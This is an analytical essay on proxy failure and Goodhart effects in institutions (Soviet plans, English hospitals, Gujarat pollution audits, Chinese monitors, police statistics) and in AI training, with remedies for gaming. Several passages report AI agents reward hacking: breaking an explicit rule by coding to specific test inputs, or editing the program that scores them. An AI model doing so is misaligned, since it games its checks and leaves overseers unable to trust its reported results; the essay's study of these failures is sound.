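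In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In open failure, the proxy was poor to begin with. In closed failure, it gets worse because people or programs are trying to improve their score on it. Injury rates fail in both ways, because they never measured the risk of an explosion and targeting them tempts people to leave injuries unrecorded. Relying more heavily on a proxy may still help in an open failure but usually makes a closed one worse.

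### When maximising a proxy does harm

The four premises imply that the score will improve more than performance on the goal. They do not imply that performance on the goal will fall, because easy ways of raising the score might neither help nor harm it. That conclusion requires a further condition, which Neth tries to identify in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

Neth starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that a robot drives every feature missing from its score to that feature's lowest level. Their second theorem, about unlimited losses, relies on a technical condition called compactness, which Neth finds unsatisfactory. It does not guarantee that people end up worse off than they started, because the missing features may already be near their lowest levels. It also excludes cases where losses are limited, although maximising a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

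Neth replaces it with two simpler conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible outcome, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy completely then cannot produce the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some missing feature is above its lowest level today, and every possible outcome with that feature at its lowest level is worse than today. Maximising the proxy completely is then worse than doing nothing.

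An example from the paper shows the difference. Suppose that people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, that overall value is x + y, and that neither can be negative. Resources are limited, so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each additional unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. Dividing resources equally gives the highest total, 6.64, with happiness and beauty each at about 3.32. Because beauty is hard to measure, a planner maximises happiness alone. This raises happiness to about 4.25 but reduces beauty to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25.

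If the planner began with 3 units of each, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25, and Actual Balance held. If the planner began with 2 of each, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, so even this very one-sided policy was better than leaving things alone. Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, since the planner could have reached 6.64. Measuring and pursuing both features instead of happiness alone would be worthwhile only if the effort reduced the total by no more than that shortfall of about 2.4.

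The starting point may help to explain why some targets did more good than others. English patients in the late 1990s could wait more than a year for an operation, and China in the 1980s had few good roads or power stations. In both places people badly lacked what the target promoted, so even a crude target could do a lot of good before the features it neglected mattered more. This is only an interpretation, since nobody has measured the features in Neth's conditions.

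The theorems also concern what happens when something maximises a proxy completely, which institutions rarely do. English hospitals delayed follow-up appointments, with terrible results for some patients, but they did not abolish them. Neth admits that the theorems do not show how soon the harm begins. The model also leaves out people who respond strategically, a large omission for a theory of institutions. Neth expects proxy failure to matter more for AI, because developers train it with increasing amounts of computing power and may deploy one system across the whole world.

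### Davies's objection

Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, would object to treating all this as one problem, because Goodhart was writing about intermediate targets such as the money supply, and gaming is a separate matter. Davies considers teaching to the test a pure case of Goodhart's law, and would rather call it "not testing for the outcomes you want".

An indicator can fail because it leaves out part of what matters or because someone tampers with the result, and the two failures need different remedies. If a mathematics test covers too little mathematics, a broader test will help, but it will not stop a teacher from correcting the answers after the pupils have gone home. Similarly, AI developers can train a reward model on more human judgements, but this will not stop an agent from editing the program that calculates its score.

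The objection does not defeat the four-premise argument, because that argument does not rest on Goodhart's law. It also applies when an institution targets the very thing it cares about. Nobody can reward an ambulance service for its crews' actual response times, only for the recorded ones. The records do not show when the two differ, and English ambulance trusts exploited the difference.

Targeting the outcome also requires people to agree on what it is. Manheim lists confusion about the goal among the main causes of bad metrics. Low inflation and fewer smallpox infections are unusually clear goals. A school system that took Davies's advice would first have to decide how much arithmetic matters compared with art.

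### Staff as the optimiser, or the whole institution

Institutions can be compared with machine optimisers in two ways. In the first, the institution corresponds to the AI's designer and the people it governs correspond to the program. Soviet planners, for example, decided how factories were scored, and factory directors searched for ways to raise their scores. All the institutional cases support this version, because in each one a higher authority set a measure and the people under it found easy ways to satisfy it.

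In the second version, the whole institution is the optimiser. People who compare corporations with AI usually mean this version, with profit as the score and human welfare as the goal. In *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), a University of Bonn interview about the theory, Braganza says that profit and consumption are only proxies. According to standard economics they track welfare, but a company can profit by polluting a river or selling something addictive. Braganza also recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the managers of a paperclip factory tell a very powerful AI to maximise production and it turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. The comparison suggests that a large company maximising profit is a weaker optimiser of the same kind.

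BP's refinery at Texas City is the best example of a single organisation pursuing a number. BP's bonus scheme there gave cost five times as much weight as safety, and the people who died had no share in the savings. AI companies that test many versions of a model and publish only the best score are another example.

Yet the evidence for the first version weakens the second, because a company whose employees game its internal targets is not maximising its profit. Salespeople at Wells Fargo who opened fake accounts raised their bonuses at the bank's expense, and a refinery explosion does not benefit shareholders either.

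Competition can reduce this internal gaming. John and colleagues imagine a company that judges its sales department by revenue. The department judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make, so the staff keep their calls short and sell less. The company loses money until its managers stop the practice or it goes bankrupt. Soviet factories had no such check. But competition only makes a company better at pursuing profit, so where profit and welfare conflict, a well-run company may do more harm than a badly run one.

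Competition also differs from machine training. Jonathan Bartlett, who writes on theoretical biology, argues in a commentary that selection only removes failures and cannot invent anything. People inside companies have to think of new practices, and it may take years of competition to show which ones work, whereas training generates attempts and reinforces the successful ones many thousands of times. Bad practices can also survive for a long time. The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols points out that a society can maintain an illusion of success for decades or even centuries, and Soviet planning lasted for six decades.

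### What people know and what they want

People often share the goal behind a target. The psychologist Bruce Burns argues that rat tails might have worked reasonably well as a measure if Hanoi's residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the French did. He compares this with a rule for treating heart attack patients based on at most three yes-or-no questions. It is a crude proxy for a full diagnosis, but doctors want their patients to live, so they do not exploit it. Burns concludes that the remedy for proxy failure may sometimes be to bring people's aims closer together rather than to find a better proxy. Most English hospital staff agreed that long waits were bad, which may have limited the damage done by the targets.

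People also usually know when they are cheating. Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, who study how people think, describe a child who is told to put a tablet down and understands what is meant, but places it on the table and keeps watching. They contrast this with an engineer who writes a formula for a machine without noticing that it doesn't express what the engineer wants. They argue that a person reading the formula would infer its purpose, but that most machines are not built to do so.

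That contrast was sharper for older systems than it is for today's AI agents, which receive instructions in ordinary language. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against writing code for specific test inputs, and many broke it, so a missing instruction cannot explain their cheating. It is still unclear whether they have anything like a person's knowledge of doing wrong.

People who know that something is wrong can refuse to do it, and how an authority treats them affects whether they do. Fernández-Dols describes an experiment in which people could earn money by misreporting a coin toss. People lied when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when they were clear and fair. The stakes were small, so the result may not apply to a factory director whose career is in danger. AI models can also decline to cheat, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported Vaid's faulty test every time it saw that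 a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

Machines have no close equivalent to the fear of punishment, though training can make a penalised behaviour rarer. In people, that fear can either discourage false reports or encourage them. Soviet courts imprisoned managers for false reports, but during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials lied about the harvest because those who told the truth risked being branded rightists.

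The greatest difference is that the people in charge of an institution can benefit from the gaming. An engineer who finds a robot hand hovering in front of a ball instead of grasping it wants to correct the fault, because a hand that cannot grasp is useless. When a Soviet tank factory fell half a month behind, the provincial party secretary knew and helped to hide it, since his own reputation depended on the factory's reports. British ministers also gained from good waiting-time figures and did little to check them. Gaming can therefore persist in an institution long after its leaders have discovered it. AI developers can benefit too, since an inflated benchmark score can attract customers, but they seldom gain from a model that cheats its own users.

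Machines can search much more widely than institutions. A factory director under a monthly plan could try something new in 12 reports a year, while Gao and colleagues let a computer choose from 60,000 answers to a single question. Moldoveanu argues that employees usually outwit their employers because they understand the work better, which is why the employer hired them. John and colleagues reply that an agent need not be clever if enough variations are tried, and machine training is a good example.

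Both institutions and AI developers can revise a measure once they see that it has failed. John and colleagues use the term "proxy treadmill" for the contest that often follows, in which the regulator changes the measure, the agents find a way round it, and the rules become more complicated. In Hanoi, paying for rat tails instead of corpses made matters worse, because a rat can live without its tail. AI developers have a great advantage because they can discard a model that has learned to exploit its score and retrain an earlier copy with a different one. When Soviet planners changed a quota, managers still remembered how they had met the last one.

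### Value capture

In most of the cases, people knew that the number and the goal were different, but sometimes they may stop noticing the difference. "Value Capture", an article by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen that Neth discusses, describes how people with rich and subtle values adopt a simplified version of them, usually a number. A researcher who once cared about understanding something may end up caring about citations, even when no one offers a reward for them.

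The earlier machinist example shows why this could be worse than gaming. The machinist had a motive of strength s = 1 to do both parts of the job well, making pieces and maintaining the machine. With no bonus, effort on each was 0.67 and the work was worth 0.44 to the firm. Suppose that after years of piecework the machinist cares only about pieces. Even with no bonus, effort is now 1 on pieces and zero on maintenance, and the work is worth nothing. The firm could fix the earlier distortion by abolishing the bonus, but that will not help here because the machinist's own motive has changed.

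Neth agrees that value capture is often bad, but notes that a simple number can also help people make decisions. Neth argues that the harm comes from maximising the number, for the reasons set out in the two balance conditions. For example, someone may be healthier for checking a step counter now and then, but not for walking on an injured foot to reach 10,000 steps.

None of the cases really tests value capture, because that would require knowing what people cared about both before and after the target was introduced. Campbell's account of the Vietnam War comes closest, since it describes commanders for whom having bodies to count became an aim in itself. The BP managers who trusted a low injury rate seem instead to have been mistaken about how safe the refinery was, a factual error that better information can correct.

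Value capture has a loose parallel in machines. Vaid's agents received no reward for passing tests, yet many still cheated to pass them because of habits formed in training. But in value capture, a number replaces a richer set of values, and nobody has shown that these models had such values about what makes code good before training rewarded them for passing tests.

### Established similarities and analogies

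The best-established similarity is that a targeted score rises by more than an independent measure of the same thing. Researchers have found this in institutions by comparing Texas test scores with a national test, Chinese industrial output with tax records, and English emergency waiting times with a patient survey. They have found it in machines by checking scores against a second reward model and by auditing how AI agents passed their tests. Each comparison has weaknesses, but these differ so much that they are unlikely to explain all the results.

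There is also good evidence that greater pressure can produce more gaming in both institutions and machine optimisers. Cheating in Chicago's weak classes increased when the city put low-scoring schools on probation, and a wider search by a model increased the gap between the proxy score and the gold score. But gaming is not inevitable in either case, because people under the same pressure behaved very differently from one another, and so did models.

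It is much less certain that institutions follow the curve seen in machines, where quality rises, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues could increase the pressure step by step and measure quality each time. Nobody has done that with a hospital target or an output plan. The closest case is Texas, where pressure on schools to escape the lowest rating helped weak pupils, while the chance of a higher rating harmed them. However, the two groups of schools also differed in size and intake. In most of the institutional cases, the goal improved, but by less than the score. Riazan's cattle herds and China's grain harvests did collapse, but impossible pledges and disastrous farm policies contributed along with gaming.

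The idea that a whole corporation is a kind of AI is still an analogy. It draws attention to harms that profit doesn't measure, but no study in these cases compares how a company and a trained model respond to the same change in their scores. Theorems about machines that maximise completely are only suggestive for institutions, because their members tire, disagree and sometimes report one another.

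## Ways of making a target harder to game

Members of an institution sometimes report one another for gaming a target, but managers cannot depend on this to get honest figures. The table lists six remedies that are more deliberate.

| Remedy | Gaming it blocks | Main cost | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Misreporting | Staff and equipment | Bribe the measurer or tamper with the instrument |
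| Random checks | Misreporting | Repeat visits | Behave well only when they expect a visit |
| Several indicators | Effort diversion | Paperwork and conflicting aims | Concentrate on the easiest ones |
| Undisclosed or changing criteria | Effort diversion and coaching | Risk and distrust | Learn the criteria from insiders |
| Weaker rewards | Every form, to some extent | Less effort | Cheat where it costs nothing |
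| Judgement by people | Neglect of unmeasured work | Time and favouritism | Flatter assessors or stage what they see |

The easiest precaution is to imagine, before introducing a metric, how people could game it. Manheim recommends this and calls it "pre-gaming". If Texas officials had asked how a school could raise its pass rate without teaching pupils more, they might have noticed the exemption for special education pupils.

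### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on independent checking comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. An audit firm measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases in three seasons of the year. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the firm. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report, but plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

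Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants. They left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233, which they chose at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
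- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, although the results there affected nobody's pay. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for soot and dust, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59 per cent of plants over the limit and only 19 per cent in that band. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure anything.

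Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from picking better firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old rules. Water pollution clearly fell, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report. The average also depends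 partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had some effect of its own. Some cheating continued under the new rules. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of soot and dust readings just below the limit, whereas 14 per cent of the engineers' readings fell there. Plants also knew the audit dates in advance and could run their cleaning equipment on the day. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

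A random check deters lying only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a plant offers an auditor 10,000 rupees for a false reading, and engineers repeat one reading in five. An auditor who cares only about money will refuse if the penalty for getting caught is more than 50,000 rupees. If engineers repeat only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 100,000. More audits would have done little in the Soviet Union, where the party rarely punished plan fraud severely.

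### Automatic air monitors in China

China tried to take local officials out of the measurement of air pollution by automating its monitors. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared each city's reported pollution just before and just after the day its monitoring was automated. There was no reason for actual pollution to rise on exactly that day, so a sudden jump in the figures would suggest that the earlier ones were too low.

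In 654 such comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, which differences between the old and new instruments would not easily explain. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change, which suggests that they had protected themselves too little because of the false figures.

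An automatic monitor takes readings without an inspector who could be bribed, but officials can still interfere with the air that reaches it. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the inlets of some monitors with cotton gauze, and a court later sent them to prison.

### Police who both fight and count crime

Outsiders cannot observe burglaries as easily as they can sample the air. The police usually decide how to record crimes, and the public judges them by those records. Gibilisco and Horz (2026), in *Juking the Stats: Policing, Misreporting, and Policy Evaluation*, model a potential offender, who decides whether to break the law, and an enforcer, such as a police force, which decides how hard to work and what to report. Because the enforcer cares what others will conclude from its report, it may report too few crimes or too many. In the model, the same conditions can lead to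 more than one stable outcome.

A policy may change how police record crime as well as how much crime occurs, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 robberies a year and its police record 900. A new policy reduces robberies to 950, but it also pressures commanders to show results, and they record only 760. Recorded robberies fell by about 16 per cent, while actual robberies fell by 5 per cent. Comparing the city with others that lack the policy would not remove the error, because only this city's recording has changed.

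The error can also make a good policy look useless. If robberies fall to 900 and residents now trust the police enough to report every one, the recorded figure stays at 900. *Rethinking the Conclusion that Community Policing Does Not Reduce Crime* (2020) raises this possibility about programmes that bring police closer to residents.

Gibilisco and Horz also find that making manipulation harder or riskier can increase misreporting, possibly because people more readily believe a low crime figure when they know it is hard to fake, which makes a fake more valuable. This result is theoretical, and stricter checking clearly improved the figures in Gujarat and China. But those reforms gave outsiders or machines a role in the measurement, whereas a heavier fine for falsifying crime reports leaves the police in charge of the record.

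A dispute in Washington, D.C., shows how unreliable records can obstruct an evaluation. In the summer of 2025 President Trump put the city's police under federal control for a month and began a law enforcement operation. Local officials said that crime was already falling, and the federal government accused the police of manipulating the figures. *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026) reports that the city's inspector general reviewed the data for 2015 to 2025 and found that controls on crime reporting had broken down, although the review did not indicate fraud or intent. In 2013 the police department had dissolved an independent unit that reviewed crime reports, and misclassified crimes then went uncorrected.

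Critics said the faulty statistics had hidden the operation's true effect. Whether they were right depends on how the errors changed over time. If the police missed the same share of crimes before and during the operation, the percentage fall in recorded crime would be accurate, as in Nove's law of equal cheating. If recording improved once the accusations began, the fall would look smaller than it was, and if recording got worse, the fall would look larger. The inspector general recommended a permanent independent team with the power to send reports back to officers for correction. This would help with future evaluations, but it cannot recover crimes that nobody recorded.

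Punishing officers for false results may also help. Adamson and Rentschler (2025), in *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, ran an experiment that varied how severely officers were reprimanded for punishing innocent people. Stronger reprimands led to fewer false punishments and did not change crime. The clearance rate made the police look better when they were doing worse. The false confessions Skolnick described in the 1960s had the same effect.

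### Adding indicators

A second indicator can discourage people from neglecting whatever it measures, which is why refineries now track leaks as well as injuries. But an institution with more indicators still has to decide what it wants. Huxiu's *1600座公园，引发了一道现代管理学难题* (2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses Shanghai's plan to increase its parks from 1,100 to 1,600 by 2030. City auditors had found that four visitor stations in its parks, completed in 2023, had never properly opened to the public. The city could also count visitors, but a park that protects birds may be better with fewer visitors. It could reward low maintenance costs, but managers might then postpone repairs. Staff would also have to collect and check every extra figure.

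How an institution combines its indicators affects how easily they can be gamed. Suppose a hospital is marked out of 100 for waiting times, infection control and follow-up care, and needs an average of 70. It can pass with 100, 90 and 20 while almost abandoning follow-up care. A minimum of 60 on each would prevent this. But with many separate minimums, good hospitals will often fail by chance. If a good hospital has a 5 per cent chance of missing each minimum, and the results are independent, it has about a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten.

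Extra indicators also do little to prevent gaming if the people being assessed report them all themselves. Huxiu reports that departments in a district of Hangzhou, in eastern China, rated 166 of 209 projects for 2021 (79 per cent) as excellent. Finance officials reviewed the same projects and gave that rating to only 112. Different scoring methods may explain part of the gap.

A second indicator is often best used as an audit measure, like the American national assessment. If the institution punishes people whenever the second figure looks bad, that figure becomes another target.

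### Keeping the criteria uncertain

Students who do not know the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service tests in 1830, and in 2004 Bevan and Hood proposed more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals for the same reason. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the benefits of such uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks.

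They extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a job with two tasks. The employer can now measure both tasks, though imperfectly, and wants a balance between them, but only the employee knows which task they find easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee has ten hours to divide between tasks A and B and finds A slightly easier. Under an announced scheme, the employer pays £1 an hour for either task. Under an uncertain scheme, the employer tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns £2 an hour and which earns nothing.

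| Hours on A and B | Announced pay | Pay if the coin picks A | Pay if the coin picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| 6 and 4 | £10 | £12 | £8 |
| 5 and 5 | £10 | £10 | £10 |

Under the announced scheme, the employee earns £10 however they divide their time, so they spend all ten hours on A. Under the uncertain scheme, average pay is still £10, but neglecting B brings a one-in-two chance of earning nothing, so an employee who dislikes risk will do some of both. They may still spend more time on A and accept some risk, and the employer has to pay more on average to compensate them for that risk.

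Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced scheme is better in any of three situations:

- The employer already knows which task the employee finds easier.
- The employee does not mind risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The employer has too little to gain from a balance between them.

If the employer chooses the rates well, uncertain criteria work better than announced ones when the employee only slightly prefers one task. They also work better when the employee strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure results with little random error. The same is true when the random errors in the two measures tend to move together, because spreading effort would then do little to reduce the risk anyway. The comparison covers only schemes that pay a fixed rate per unit of each result. A more complicated announced formula might also get employees to balance their effort, but it could be hard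 for the employer to design and for employees to understand.

In the main version of the model, the employer commits to the coin toss and both possible pay rates before the work begins. A manager who chooses the criteria after seeing the results could also make employees hedge, but could use that choice to favour friends. Manheim warns that managers who apply metrics selectively can use them to justify decisions made for other reasons, and that secrecy makes people less likely to see a system as fair. Drawing the criteria publicly from a published list would keep much of the uncertainty without giving managers this power.

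American law schools show why a ranking organisation may still prefer secrecy. *U.S. News* published the formula for its influential rankings, and some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures. In 2010 the magazine indicated that it would disclose less of its method. That makes it harder for schools to work out which trick would raise their rank most, but also harder for applicants to tell whether the ranking measures what they care about. Secrecy doesn't stop schools from falsifying records, since a school can falsify every figure that might count.

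### Weaker rewards and human judgement

The machinist example showed that a weak reward reduces the temptation to game a target. But it also gives people less reason to improve, as the contrast between English and Scottish waiting times suggests. Sometimes an institution can change how a reward grows with results instead of changing its size. If a Soviet director's bonus had risen steadily with output, the last 1 per cent of the plan would have been worth little more than any other, and the threshold effect would have disappeared. But the director would still have gained a little from every invented ton. Planners could have weakened the ratchet effect by fixing targets several years ahead and refusing to raise them after a good result.

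Human assessors can consider things that no formula includes, as Transocean's pay committee did when it overruled its bonus formula. But assessors can visit only a few places, and people can deceive them, as Chinese officials did with fake mounds of grain during the Great Leap. Assessors can also reward loyalty, which an institution can limit by requiring written reasons and having someone else repeat a random sample of assessments, much as the engineers did in Gujarat.

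### The burden on honest staff

Every check takes up honest people's time and will put some of them under suspicion. Suppose teachers have cheated in 50 of 1,000 classes, and a statistical test flags 60 per cent of the cheating classes and 2 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 30 cheating classes and 19 honest ones, so nearly two in five of the flagged classes are honest. Institutions should therefore check a suspicious result again before punishing anyone, as Chicago did when it retested suspected classes before firing teachers.

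Auditors in Gujarat faced a similar risk, because a plant's emissions could change between the auditor's visit and the engineers' visit, typically ten days later. Duflo and colleagues averaged the differences between the two sets of readings over nine pollutants before setting an auditor's pay, so one odd reading would cost an honest auditor little.

Weak checking is unfair to honest auditors. Under Gujarat's old rules, an auditor who charged enough to cover taking every sample had to compete with firms that sold reports for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. The new rules raised the fee and stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor, so auditors could do the job properly without losing customers.

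### The case for a simple target

All these remedies make a target more expensive or more complicated, and simplicity has advantages. Huxiu describes a chain of 100 shops whose head office cannot watch every counter but can see from sales and stock figures which shops need attention. A finance department also cannot set a budget for a project whose only stated aim is to improve citizens' lives. Manheim adds that people respond better to a metric they understand and to quick feedback.

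Simple targets also expose failure, because an institution without a published standard can explain away almost any result. No Child Left Behind required schools to report separate results for poor and minority pupils, so a school could no longer hide those pupils' low scores behind a good average.

Defenders of targets also argue that numbers limit favouritism, because a manager who must promote people by published results cannot easily promote a friend with bad ones. Personal judgement can also be abused, and the abuse may be harder to detect. A biased assessment of someone's character leaves no trace like the visible spike in the altered ambulance records in England. This argument holds only if the results are reported honestly. If nobody checks them, a simple target benefits whoever is most willing to lie, as it did for a time in Riazan.

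A single number is the best available choice when it directly measures a large part of the goal, performance on it is very poor, and someone independent can check the record. Hospital waiting times in England around 2000 met the first two conditions, and a patient survey partly met the third. A single number can also be right in an emergency, when everyone agrees on the most urgent task and will accept some neglect of other work until it is done. The institution should decide in advance when to review the target, because the neglected work becomes more important as the emergency passes.

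If nobody independent can check a figure, managers can still use it to look for problems, but they should be slow to base pay or dismissals on it. Better checking will not help when a figure covers only a small part of the goal, as injury rates do for safety at refineries.
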